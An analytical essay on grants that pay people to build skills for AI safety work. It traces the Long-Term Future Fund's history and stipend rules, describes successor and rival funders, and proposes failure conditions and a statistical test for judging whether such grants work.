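# Upskilling as a justification for grants to independent AI safety researchers

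## What upskilling grants are and who makes them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy. Many of the people who want to work in it trained for something else, such as physics, software engineering or law. Since at least 2019, charitable funders have paid some of them to spend a few months or a year learning what the work requires. These payments are upskilling grants, whose main stated purpose is to build the recipient's skills or test their suitability for a field rather than to produce a given result. Many recipients spend the period as independent researchers, living on a stipend with no employer or university post for that work.

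The case for an upskilling grant depends on what the recipient will do later, often in a job they have not yet been offered. This leaves open what outcome would show that the grant had failed, how often anyone has checked, and whether funders accept weak projects as upskilling when they would have rejected them as research.

### Research grants, fellowships and scholarships

A research grant pays for a result that an outsider can look for. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donors' money, specialised in small grants of this sort. In February 2023 it paid $8,000 for six weeks' work on a series of blog posts that would explain to computer scientists singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Three months earlier it had paid $96,000 for a year of "upskilling in technical AI alignment research" (alignment is the problem of making AI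 systems pursue the goals that people intend), a description that names no product.

The fund lists both upskilling grants and research grants as a "research stipend". Some grants also combine the two purposes. For example, a $30,000 grant in January 2023 funded 18 months of "independent alignment research and upskilling", with a research agenda as the focus. Classifying them requires judging which purpose comes first, so any count of upskilling grants will vary a little depending on who is counting.

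A fellow may learn as much as someone on an upskilling grant, but a fellowship adds supervision by people who know the field. Pivotal's research fellowship in London, for example, ran for nine weeks from February to April 2026 and offered experienced mentors, research managers, workshops and a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. The LTFF has also funded supervision. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to SERI MATS (now MATS), an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Many MATS fellows then applied to the fund for money to continue independently, so the same person often receives one form of support after the other.

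A PhD scholarship also supports training, over several years, but the university supplies a supervisor and examiners who can fail the candidate. AI safety funders pay for some of these scholarships too. In October 2022, an LTFF grant of $64,000 freed a doctoral student from teaching.

### Who applies, and what the money buys

In 2023 the LTFF described its grantees as people starting a career, people considering a move to a higher-impact one, and people with several years' experience in their field. Every applicant had to show some evidence of the skills needed for the planned work or study. A grant would also generally either fund a project with the potential to improve humanity's long-term prospects or support the career of someone with a strong interest in a priority area. The fund's examples of career support were conference travel, online courses and "funding to allow time for skill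 development". An applicant could therefore qualify without proposing a project that the fund thought valuable in itself.

Most of the money pays for the recipient's time. In October 2022 one recipient got $8,720 for three and a half months of practice in machine-learning engineering, and another got $55,000 for six months of further study in machine learning. In March 2023 a mathematician with doctoral-level training received $5,300 to spend three months learning machine learning and replicating a paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Other grants paid for a course or an examination. One provided $2,000 in March 2023 for a certificate in penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weak points, and another provided $7,500 in April 2023 for a university course on the mathematics of machine learning. Grants also cover computing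 and travel, usually as minor items. The stipend has to cover more than a salary of the same size would, because recipients buy their own health insurance and find their own workspace.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF began in 2017 as one of several funds run by EA Funds, which collects donations from people in the effective altruism movement and has specialists give them away. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. The LTFF's first upskilling grant seems to date from its April 2019 round, which totaled $923,150. The fund gave $10,000, the smallest award of the round, to someone who wanted to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a PhD in machine learning. The manager who recommended the grant argued that time for self-study matters most to people on a conventional academic path, who might otherwise go straight into making AI systems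 more capable.

At that point the fund was small. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it held three rounds a year with about 50 applications in each. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Bergal replaced the rounds with rolling applications, and from March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The average grant changed little, from roughly $38,000 to $35,000, but the share of applicants who received grants rose from about 16% to about 30%. These figures cover all of the fund's grants, and only some of those were for upskilling. A manager said in 2023 that the fund had made upskilling grants in large numbers for only a few years, so most of them date from this period of growth.

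The staff did not grow to match. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. By then, one manager typically reviewed each application, with the chair as a second reviewer. Bergal thought the quality of the grants had held up but speed and reliability had suffered. A former manager, commenting on the same post, was more worried, saying that managers short of time relied on personal networks and that applicants they already knew were much more likely to get funding.

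### Seventy per cent of an industry salary

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explained in 2023 how the LTFF set stipends. For new and unproven grantees, the managers commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn in industry. They estimated this figure from the pay for similar work where the grantee would live, then compared it with the request. If the two were close, they granted the request. If not, they considered an adjustment, and they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

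For someone who could earn $150,000 a year as an engineer, 70% is $105,000, or $52,500 for six months. That is close to the $55,000 grant of October 2022 and to a March 2023 grant of $50,000 for six months of upskilling. The mathematician's $5,300 for three months comes to about $21,000 a year, far below 70% of most industry salaries for people with that training. In practice, the heuristic seems to work more as a check on expensive requests than as a pay scale, and someone who asks for little could receive a small grant.

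Parikh wanted people to be able to move into useful work without a huge sacrifice, and also wanted the fund to save money and discourage "grifters". Oliver Habryka, another manager, used the same benchmark. He worried about people who would prefer a grant to a job because they expected less supervision and thought they could get by without much legible progress, meaning progress that an outsider can find and judge. A 30% discount makes a grant less attractive to these people, but it can still be a good deal for anyone whose real prospects in industry are worse than the fund estimates.

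One reader asked why the fund did not match academic pay, since much of the work resembled academic research. The reply was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, while a fund can offer only money.

Under the heuristic, the size of an upskilling grant depends on what the recipient could earn elsewhere. A large published sum therefore indicates that the recipient had a well-paid alternative, but is very weak evidence of how much the fund expected the grant to achieve.

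### The special note

In 2023 the LTFF published a "special note on upskilling grants" at its lawyers' request. According to the note, one of the fund's charitable purposes is to encourage "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to think about global catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, and to find solutions. The fund does this by paying such people to research issues like alignment so that they learn more about them, potentially change their career path, or both.

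The note is two sentences long, and its wording matters because it is the closest thing to an official statement of what these grants are for. The intended result is a change in the recipient. Research is the means, and the note mentions no paper, code or finding that the grant should produce. Gaining knowledge is enough by itself, because of the "and/or", and the change of career need only be potential. Lawyers presumably wanted to show that paying a private person to study serves a charitable purpose, and the note does show this. It would be unfair to assume that the managers hoped for nothing more, but the note doesn't tell donors what a disappointing upskilling grant would look like.

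### After the LTFF

The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh gives the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026): the managers had other work they thought more valuable, other funders had built large programmes, including career transition grants, and some of the grants he liked best had become a legal burden for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. His examples of legally burdensome grants included grants to individuals. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share applications and costs. About $0.9 million went to a successor as seed money.

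The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. In announcing it, EA Funds put the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. The new fund argues that AI safety already has plenty of ways to develop people, among which it lists "upskilling grants", but that organisations able to hire them are scarce. It will mostly back early-stage projects, typically with less than $150,000 each.

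The new fund can still make upskilling grants, though its strategy does not single them out. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists "training for researchers or practitioners" among the things the fund supports, and individuals can apply at any time. The launch post and the fund's page commit the fund to quarterly public reports but do not require any result or report from grantees, though a grant agreement may add terms. The launch post also tells donors to expect that most grants "will yield no or modest returns" and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, has not evaluated this fund and will most likely do so in early 2027, according to its *Transformative AI Fund* page.

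Open Philanthropy, the largest older funder in the area, became Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025 and still pays individuals to move into work on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, certificates and independent study, for people at any career stage and in any country. Its example applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some interpretability projects, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget and a CV. Recipients must tell the funder about other income during the grant, and the funder may then change the amount. Coefficient Giving publishes no standard sum, but Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving Open Philanthropy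 advised, records $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025 under *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. That total includes degrees as well as self-study. A separate award of February 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, came to about $4.83 million over two years.

Manifund is a website where people post projects and "regrantors", individuals with a budget to give away, choose which to fund in their own time. An upskilling proposal there competes with everything else on the site. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* category, as it stood in 2025, showed seven active projects and a total of $344,000. The MATS training programme stood at $290,000, and an office for AI safety researchers in Serbia at $10,500.

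BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that also runs AI safety courses, sets the most explicit terms. Its *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000, and it has awarded 84 of them for a total of $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates on progress against milestones, and write a final report on what they produced, what they learned and how their plans changed. BlueDot may follow up later. Recipients who find a job partway through return the unspent money. BlueDot generally will not pay for a master's degree or a PhD. Its *Grants* page also lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, with $4.3 million spread over 1,359 awards, or about $3,200 each.

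BlueDot has also moved away from the word. An earlier version of its career transition page gave upskilling as a purpose of the grant, while the current version refers to outputs, evidence and "a specific skill or experience bottleneck". BlueDot already advised applicants in the earlier version to plan for conversations, short projects and job applications, "not six months alone with a laptop". Coefficient Giving's physicist with the self-guided curriculum would not fit that advice well, although the two organisations began reviewing Coefficient Giving's applications together in May 2026.

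## What would count as an upskilling grant failing

BlueDot's recipients agree to milestones, so BlueDot can tell when they miss one. Few of the LTFF's one-line grant summaries contain anything comparable. To judge whether such a grant failed, a funder has to decide what the grant was for and state a failure condition in advance, meaning an outcome that would show the grant did not achieve its purpose.

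People who defend upskilling grants tend to claim that the recipient gains skill, learns whether the work suits them, enters the field sooner, and goes on to do useful work they would not otherwise have done. A different outcome counts against each claim. For example, someone can learn a great deal but never enter the field, or enter it a year early but do nothing useful there. Some of these outcomes take years to appear.

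### The four claims

Skill is the easiest outcome to check, since a funder can test it within weeks of the last payment. After six months of practice in machine-learning engineering, the recipient should be able to do things they could not do before, such as training a small model from scratch, reproducing a published result or passing an AI safety organisation's coding test for applicants. The claim that the grant built skill fails if they still can't do these things, or if they already could before the grant. The latter may well be true, because the LTFF required applicants to show evidence of skill before it paid them. A funder who tests recipients only at the end will credit the grant with abilities they already had.

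One applicant on Manifund has made failure unusually easy to check. They have worked on measurement in data about arms trafficking and money laundering, and want six months' support to study AI safety alongside a degree. The "concrete, legible output" they promise by the end is a recalculation of the headline results of public safety evaluations, with proper statistical power. If nobody can find that recalculation after six months, the grant has missed its target. The applicant might still have learned a lot, but the funder would have to argue for that even though the promised work was missing.

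Failure is harder to identify when a grant is meant to help someone learn whether the work suits them, because the grant succeeds even if they conclude that it doesn't. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) lists several grants for a test of fit, a trial period meant to show whether a person should continue in a field. One recipient got $1,000 in July 2022 for three months, and another got $62,040 in October 2022 for nine months of part-time theoretical research.

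A grant to test fit fails if it doesn't affect the recipient's decision about whether to pursue alignment work. Someone who would have applied for alignment jobs anyway has gained nothing from the test, and neither has someone who finishes undecided and asks for another six months. A funder can check for this at the end of the grant and again about six months later, when it is clear whether the recipient acted on the answer. This is much easier if the recipient wrote down at the start what they expected to do and what would change their mind.

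A funder can make two more checks across a group of recipients. If nearly all of them conclude that they are a good fit, the trials are probably not screening anyone out, and the funder should call the money training support and judge it by the skills it produced. If employers later reject most of the people who concluded that they were a good fit, the trials gave the wrong answer.

The claim that a grant gets someone into the field sooner fails if the recipient never enters, or enters on the date they would have entered without the grant. In July 2022 the LTFF paid $4,400 for study before the start of the SERI MATS training programme, and in April 2023 it paid $14,488 for six months of upskilling before the recipient joined the Civil Service in September. In both cases the next step already had a date, so the money could not bring it forward. The case for these grants has to rest on the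 recipient gaining skills and arriving better prepared.

The claim that grants speed up entry into the field can be tested even where no date exists. Suppose grants bring people in a year early. Six months after the grants end, a larger share of recipients than of similar people without grants should be working in the field. Two years later, the others should have caught up. If the gap is still there after two or three years, the grants did more than speed people up. If there was never a gap, the grants didn't change when people entered. This test requires a comparison group, and narrowly rejected applicants are the obvious candidates.

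Donors care most about whether a grant leads to useful work that would not otherwise have happened, and a funder can hardly judge this in less than two years. A grant falls short on this measure if the recipient produces nothing that anyone uses, does good work that another funder would have paid for, or takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled.

An applicant whom one funder rejects in 2026 is more likely than before to get a grant from another, given the large programmes that Parikh cited in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. That is good for applicants, but it means each funder should claim less credit for the people it supports.

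How often a recipient displaces an equally good candidate depends on what the field is short of. If EA Funds is right that organisations are scarce, there are more capable people than jobs, and a newly trained junior who gets a job often displaces someone else. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the posts and documents available in late April, partly supports this view, finding that senior people are scarce and that the field probably needs more leaders. It also warns that in many cases the only available sources are "outdated or unreliable", so nobody can say with much confidence how often displacement happens.

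Fund managers sometimes recorded what they thought an applicant would do without the grant. In February 2023 the LTFF paid $50,000 for six months of interpretability research. The manager, Thomas Larsen, expected that the applicant would otherwise look for money elsewhere and, failing that, for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation. Those jobs were competitive and the applicant probably would not get one, so Larsen thought it was great to fund independent research instead. He also encouraged the applicant to apply for the jobs, because he thought people generally got more done inside an organisation.

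This was a research grant to someone with good early results, but the reasoning also applies to upskilling. The less likely employers are to hire someone, the more difference a grant makes to whether that person works in the field. But an employer's rejection is also evidence that the person's work will be less valuable. A funder who ignores this evidence will tend to favour the applicants whom employers are least likely to hire.

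### How the claims cover every outcome

Each of the four claims can fail, but a funder who waits for the outcome and then picks a claim to fit it will never find a failure. If the recipient stays in AI safety, the funder can say that the grant added a researcher. If the recipient leaves, they have learned that they are not a good fit. If they take a job in another field, they have transferable skills that may be useful later. If they neither publish nor find a job, they still know more than they did, which is enough under the "and/or" in the LTFF's special note. If they ask for a second grant, the first was too short.

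An argument for upskilling grants that is consistent with every possible result gives donors no reason to believe the grants work, because they would hear the same argument if the grants did nothing.

Each of these explanations can be reasonable. A three-month test of fit that sends someone back to a good career in medicine may be among the best grants a fund makes, and some people do need longer. The problem is choosing the explanation afterwards, which lets a fund count failed grants as successes even when the explanations don't cover every case. Suppose three explanations are available, and each has an independent 40% chance of fitting a grant that achieved nothing. At least one will fit 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so a fund whose grants all failed would record about 78% of them as successes.

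Funders can also learn from a failed grant. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which shares its team with the LTFF, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that some grants help it explore new areas and inform later decisions. Its example is the team's early support for Robert Miles, who makes explainer videos about AI safety. Other funders doubted that videos could work, so the team paid partly to find out, then kept funding him when they did. This is a good argument for a first experiment, but it is much weaker for the hundredth upskilling grant and fails if nobody checks the result.

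A grant can also turn out badly without having been a bad idea. Linchuan Zhang, another LTFF manager, drew this distinction when he reviewed a $71,000 grant for work on the regulation of prediction markets in the United States. With hindsight he was still "a bit confused" about how happy to be with the result, but he continued to believe that the grant had been a good one *ex ante*, that is, given what he knew when he made it. He may well have been right, since no single outcome can show that a grant was unwise when it was made. But only a record of many grants can show whether a grantmaker has good judgment.

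An upskilling grant can do harm, which is worse than failing to help. The ARM Fund tries to screen out potentially harmful grants, and says it is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI progress. Most technical upskilling grants pay for people to learn machine learning, which companies need to make AI systems more capable. A recipient who learns it well and then joins a team doing that work has gained skill, changed careers and found a good job, but the funder would have preferred that they learned nothing. People can disagree about which jobs should count as successes, since many safety researchers work at AI companies. A funder can still decide this before making a grant, for instance by counting a job on a safety team as a success but not one on a product team.

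A grant manager can avoid choosing an explanation afterwards by writing one sentence when they approve the grant, stating which of the four claims it mainly rests on and what would count against that claim. A grant meant to place someone in a safety job has then failed if the person goes back to physics, even if they are glad to have learned that safety work didn't suit them.

One objection to stating a target is that grant managers might choose whichever claim is easiest to satisfy, and a test of fit is very easy to satisfy. In that case, the number to watch is the share of recipients whom the trials rule out. A more serious objection is that a stated target pushes people towards safe projects with visible results and away from slow reading and odd ideas. This is a real problem for research but a smaller one for training, where the funder can ask what the person is now able to do without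 asking for a discovery.

### The reply from hits-based giving

The best defence of upskilling grants accepts that most of them will come to little. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Coefficient Giving regards them as equally good. If the risky grant failed, the donor would learn almost nothing about whether choosing it was right, because a good grant of this kind fails nine times out of ten. Likewise, a funder learns almost nothing about whether an upskilling grant was a good choice when one recipient spends six months on linear algebra and returns to an old job.

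If each grant has a 10% chance of success, a single failure doesn't show that the grant was a mistake, but a fund's results across many grants can show that the estimate was wrong. A fund that makes a hundred such grants should expect about ten successes. If it gets one, either it was very unlucky or the odds were lower than 10%.

Coefficient Giving funds work without strong evidence behind it, but it tries to back only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and it will not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Its staff forecast the odds of success and track the forecasts. It also suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, which it treats as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

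It is less settled how much failure hits-based giving allows than its defenders sometimes suggest. The post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, which offers $1,500 to whoever carries out a study to count the hits, takes hits-based giving to mean that 90% of grants have no impact. Coefficient Giving currently expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as it predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. On that description, it would be a bad surprise if nine in ten grants achieved nothing.

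The defence also fits some of the four claims better than others. It is reasonable to treat a beginner's chance of one day doing important research as a long shot, but learning to train a model is not a long shot for a capable person with six months and a stipend. If half of a fund's recipients could not do what they had set out to learn, the fund would have chosen badly, even if another of its grants led to important research.

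### What an added researcher costs

The argument about hits depends on the cost of each success. If a $50,000 grant, the amount the LTFF paid for six months of upskilling in March 2023, has a 10% chance of adding a researcher to the field, the fund makes an average of ten grants for each researcher it adds, at a cost of $500,000. The 10% is illustrative, since in mid-2023 the managers had no public figures on results.

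Whether that is expensive depends on the counterfactual. If the person would never have entered the field and now works in it for ten years, the fund has paid $50,000 for each added year of work, on top of the salary that somebody else will pay. If the person would have entered a year later anyway, the grant buys one year and not a career, and that year costs $500,000. For comparison, in September 2022 the LTFF paid $180,000 for a year's research by an established alignment researcher who also mentored newcomers at SERI MATS. The money spent on bringing one beginner forward by a year would have covered such a person for almost three. (The same counterfactual question applies to the established researcher, who might have found the money elsewhere.)

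Most portfolios will contain both kinds of success. If half of the successes would never have entered the field and half would have entered a year later, the average success adds five and a half years at about $91,000 each. The estimate depends much more on the share of people who would never have entered than on the size of the stipend. Cutting every grant by a fifth would lower the cost per added year by a fifth, while moving that share from all of the successes to none of them would multiply it by ten.

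LTFF managers did make such adjustments. When Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked for $72,827 to run a workshop in Japan, Caleb Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, partly because of doubts about the company and partly because it might have paid for the workshop itself. He did not claim the figure was reliable. The same discount would raise the price of an added researcher from $500,000 to $2 million.

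Written calculations were uncommon, though. In the discussion under the report, one manager guessed that the fund did an explicit calculation for 5% to 20% of its grants. Another had done calculations for whole classes of grant, including grants to independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to each case. Working by class makes sense for small grants, but the rules of thumb are then only as good as the success rate assumed for the class.

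### How many grants a test needs

A funder can measure that success rate with fewer grants than one might expect. Suppose it counts a grant as a success if the recipient was not working full-time on AI safety before the grant but is doing so two years after it ends. The funder wants to know whether about 10% or about 25% of its grants succeed. At $50,000 a grant, it would spend $500,000 per researcher at the lower rate and $200,000 at the higher one.

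About 33 grants are enough. With a 10% success rate, 33 grants would produce 3.3 successes on average. With a 25% rate they would produce about 8.3. Luck spreads the actual count around these averages, by a standard deviation of about 1.7 successes at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher one. The funder needs a pass mark somewhere in between, and it wants two things from it:

- A portfolio with a true rate of 10% should reach the mark by luck no more than one time in 20. This is a one-sided test at the 5% level, and it puts the mark at least 1.645 standard deviations above 3.3, which is about 6.1.
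- A portfolio with a true rate of 25% should reach the mark at least four times in five. This is 80% power, and it puts the mark no more than 0.84 standard deviations below 8.3, which is about 6.2.

With 33 grants there is just room for a mark that does both. With 32 there is not, because the averages sit closer together relative to the spread. In one line, the number of grants needed is

((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10))² ≈ 32.7.

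Successes come in whole numbers, so the pass mark is seven out of 33. The formula approximates the number of successes with a bell curve, which is slightly optimistic for numbers this small. Calculated exactly, a portfolio with a 10% success rate has a 4% chance of passing, and one with a 25% success rate has a 75% chance. Raising the latter to 80% takes 40 grants and a pass mark of eight.

This version puts the burden of proof on the fund, which has to show that its rate is above 10%. A portfolio with a true rate of 25% would still fall short about a quarter of the time, so falling short does not prove that the rate is 10%. A more trusting donor could assume 25% and ask whether the results are bad enough to reject it, which takes about 42 grants by the same approximation.

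Either number is feasible. The LTFF's list for January 2022 to April 2023 contains more than 40 grants for upskilling, courses or independent study. Thirty-three grants of $50,000 would come to $1.65 million, less than a fifth of what the fund paid out in the year to March 2023. The funder would have to define success before looking at the outcomes, and take grants in the order it made them, since managers will remember the good ones. It would also have to trace nearly every grantee. If it confirms five successes and cannot trace eight people, the true count could be anywhere from five to 13, and the test would be inconclusive.

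The test has limits that better record-keeping would not remove. It can distinguish 10% from 25%, but distinguishing 10% from 15% would take about 250 grants. It also measures how many recipients end up in the field, not how many are there because of the grant. Measuring that would again require a comparison with people who did not get a grant.

A small study is also nearly useless for detecting rare, very large successes. Suppose the value of upskilling grants lies in the one recipient in a hundred who goes on to found an important organisation. A sample of 33 would contain no such person 72% of the time, and the fund would need about 300 grants for a 95% chance of seeing even one. A small study therefore can't refute someone who defends upskilling grants on this basis. But they have to believe that one founder is worth $5 million, the cost of a hundred grants of $50,000, and that the fund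 is choosing applicants for their promise as founders, though a six-month course in machine learning would be an odd way to look for founders.

### If AI systems do the engineering

These estimates all assume that what a recipient learns in 2026 will still be useful for some years. Much of what upskilling grants pay for is research engineering, such as writing and debugging training code, running experiments, and replicating papers. AI systems do more of this work every year, and Parikh began his explanation of why the LTFF should close with the speed of AI progress.

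Suppose an added researcher has only three useful years before AI systems take over the work, instead of ten. The table shows the cost per added year of research for $50,000 grants with a 10% chance of success.

| What the successful recipients would have done without the grant | Ten useful years | Three useful years |
|---|---|---|
| Never entered the field | $50,000 | $167,000 |
| Half never entered, half entered a year later | $91,000 | $250,000 |
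| Entered a year later | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Automation more than triples the price of the careers that looked like the best value. It does not change the price of getting someone started a year earlier, as long as the work lasts at least that long, and that year becomes a third of the person's useful time instead of a tenth. A funder who expects rapid automation should therefore care less about lifetime careers and more about speed, and should prefer a six-week grant to a twelve-month one, because a year of study would use up a third of the time that remains.

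The table assumes that a year of research is worth the same in both columns. Supporters of upskilling will object that if AI systems do the routine engineering, one capable person directing them may get through several times as much research as before. If output tripled, three years of work would be worth nine of today's, and the price in the top row would fall back to about $56,000 for each of those nine years. The result depends on whether AI systems multiply what a junior researcher contributes or replace it. They could multiply it for a few years and then replace it, which would favour quick grants to people who are nearly ready.

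Another argument for continuing upskilling grants is that the field needs a source of senior researchers. It is short of them now, and those it has learned their judgement partly by doing the engineering that AI systems are taking over. Someone has to notice when an automated experiment is wrong, and it is hard to see how a person who has never run an experiment could do that. But becoming senior takes much longer than six months, so this argument is strongest if automation is slow, which is also when the ordinary case for upskilling is strongest. If automation is fast, a funder who wants senior people would do better to recruit experienced researchers from other fields.

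There is also some evidence that employers want things nobody can learn alone. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and used the interviews to list actions for training programmes. The list includes standardised evaluations by mentors, placements inside policy work and access to production codebases, the large bodies of code that organisations run on. A recipient working at home on a stipend gets none of these. The interviews are about a year old and the field moves quickly, but better AI systems seem more likely to widen the gap between what employers want and what people can learn alone than to close it. This is because AI systems can now help with much of what a textbook or tutor used to provide, but they can't give anyone experience of working in a team.

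Cost may also matter less. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropic spending. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, $500,000 per researcher may no longer seem extravagant, and the main difficulty may be finding good uses for the money. That would justify a high cost per researcher, but not grants that add no one to the field. And if the field has too few organisations to employ researchers, funding more trainees would increase competition for posts.

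Automation also makes the easiest failure condition less reliable. A replicated paper or working code used to be decent evidence that the recipient had learned to produce it, but now it may only show that they have access to a good AI system. If an AI system did most of the work, the Manifund applicant's recalculated evaluations would still be useful to other people but would reveal less about the applicant. A funder who wants to know about skill could instead give the recipient an automated replication with a few planted errors and see how many they find.

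## What published grant lists say recipients would do

The one-line grant descriptions in the fund's payout reports are the closest thing to a written failure condition that the public can read. Bergal and colleagues published a table of LTFF grants from January 2022 to April 2023, with the purpose, amount and month of each. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over that period, but the table has 261 rows, worth $10.03 million. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. That leaves 14 grants unexplained, possibly because the fund counted some members of a team separately.

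### How the grants divide

Sorting the 261 rows means relying on their wording, since most have no longer write-up. The counts below come from applying five rules in order:

1. A grant towards a degree, including a thesis, goes under "other", because a university supervises and examines the work.
2. A grant is for skill-building if its description gives learning, gaining experience, testing fit or changing field as a purpose.
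3. A skill-building grant has a named project if the description also includes something to do besides study, and that thing is narrower than "AI safety research". A research topic, a planned article and a local group all qualify.
4. A grant is research only if it pays for research, or for tools and data that researchers would use, and the description does not mention learning.
5. Everything else is "other", including events, organisations, travel, equipment, books and videos.

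| Group | Grants | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-building only | 43 | $898,000 | $12,600 |
| Skill-building with a named project | 13 | $309,000 | $24,000 |
| Research only | 109 | $4.28 million | $25,000 |
| Other | 96 | $4.54 million | $14,800 |

The two skill-building groups make up 21% of the grants but only 12% of the money. Most of these grants were small, but the seven of $50,000 or more account for 41% of the fund's spending on skill-building.

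A few grants could fit more than one category. For example, a $25,000 grant in September 2022 for exploring biosecurity projects after a PhD in virology counts as research here, although it could equally have been for choosing a career. The line between research and "other" is even less clear, but it doesn't affect the skill-building counts.

### What an outsider could look for

Only eight of the 56 skill-building descriptions mention an output that an outsider could try to find. One recipient planned to write articles on AI governance, another to develop a course in mathematics and AI, a third to work on an experiment proposed by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and a fourth to start a research group in Buenos Aires. The count is generous because it includes a recipient who would be "documenting key learnings", perhaps only in private notes.

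Another nine grant descriptions mention no output but name a course, certificate or training programme, such as the penetration-testing certificate for $2,000, so someone could at least ask whether the recipient finished. The largest of these grants, $65,000 in November 2022, paid for six months on a published curriculum by Jacob Hilton, plus an unspecified project.

The other 39 descriptions, or 70%, contain neither. The grants they describe make up 81% of the skill-building money, because larger grants tend to have vaguer descriptions. Of the seven grants of $50,000 or more, only the one for Hilton's curriculum has a description that includes anything to check. The largest, $110,000 in June 2022, paid for a year of upskilling "to prepare for an impactful job in the field".

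The clearest example of a vague description is for the $96,000 grant of November 2022 for a year's upskilling, which gives no details of what the recipient would study, make or do next. The description of the mathematician's $5,300 grant of March 2023 includes replicating an interpretability paper, with published write-ups as a longer-term goal. If the mathematician hadn't replicated a paper after three months, they would have missed a stated goal. The recipient of the $96,000 grant could have spent the year in almost any way without contradicting the description.

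A donor who had only the two descriptions could judge the result of the smaller grant but not of the $96,000 one. That doesn't show the $96,000 grant was worse. Its recipient may have given the fund a detailed plan, and a year's study may have been worth 18 times as much as a replication.

Two other grants on the list were also for $96,000. One, in October 2022, paid for 12 months of "alignment research", which is hardly more specific than the description of the upskilling grant made a month later. The other, in February 2023, paid for 14 months' work on three research reports about communicating risk, so an outsider can check whether all three were produced.

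About 20 of the 109 research-only grants also have vague descriptions that give only a field, such as "AI safety research". The other descriptions usually include at least a question or a method, so a reader who finds a paper by the recipient can tell whether the grant paid for it.

Four of the 56 descriptions use the words "test fit". None specifies what the recipient would try or what result would persuade them to stop. The fund may have discussed this with them privately, but the published wording would also cover a recipient who tried nothing difficult and decided to continue.

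### Descriptions after April 2023

The next payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024, plus a few grants from April. Its table lists 122 grants, and six more appear only in longer write-ups. Adding the 13 grantees who asked for no public report gives 141, which matches the number of grants that Zhang and colleagues say were paid out.

Under the same rules, 20 of the 128 published grants (16%) were for skill-building, compared with 21% in the earlier list. These 20 grants totaled $439,000. Fourteen of them had a named project, compared with 13 of 56 in the earlier list.

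The descriptions also became much easier to check. Fourteen of the 20 (70%) include an output, a course, a programme or a placement, up from 30%. The share that include an output rose from 14% to 55%. The decision dates in the table show that the change began before the new report.

| Decision date | Skill-building grants | Mention an output | Mention only a course, programme or placement | Mention neither |
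|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| January–April 2023 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| May–September 2023 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| October 2023–March 2024 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Some of the 2023 descriptions could reasonably be used to judge whether a grant had failed. A $70,000 grant in August paid for six months of study to move into alignment, with goals that included solving one of 200 open problems in interpretability published by Neel Nanda, a researcher in the area. A $9,057 grant in June paid for a two-month trial to test the recipient's fit for technical research, and the recipient would write up a reflection on it. Even a $1,739 grant for six months of self-study had the goal of an academic paper.

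The improvement might be partly a matter of wording. Many of the descriptions from mid-2023 contain "goals include" or a similar phrase, which suggests that the fund had started asking applicants for goals. Zhang and colleagues explain that applicants usually wrote the descriptions themselves when they applied, and that fund managers occasionally edited them for clarity or because the project had changed. People who would previously have written "upskilling in AI safety" may have had the same plans and written more of them down. Alternatively, the fund may have become choosier, since it had less money and a higher funding bar for much of 2023.

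Written goals are useful, but "goals include" is weaker than a commitment, because a recipient who didn't solve the open problem could still say they had met other goals. Only one of the 20, a $61,000 study grant from February 2024, uses the word "deliverables", which refers to a paper and some software.

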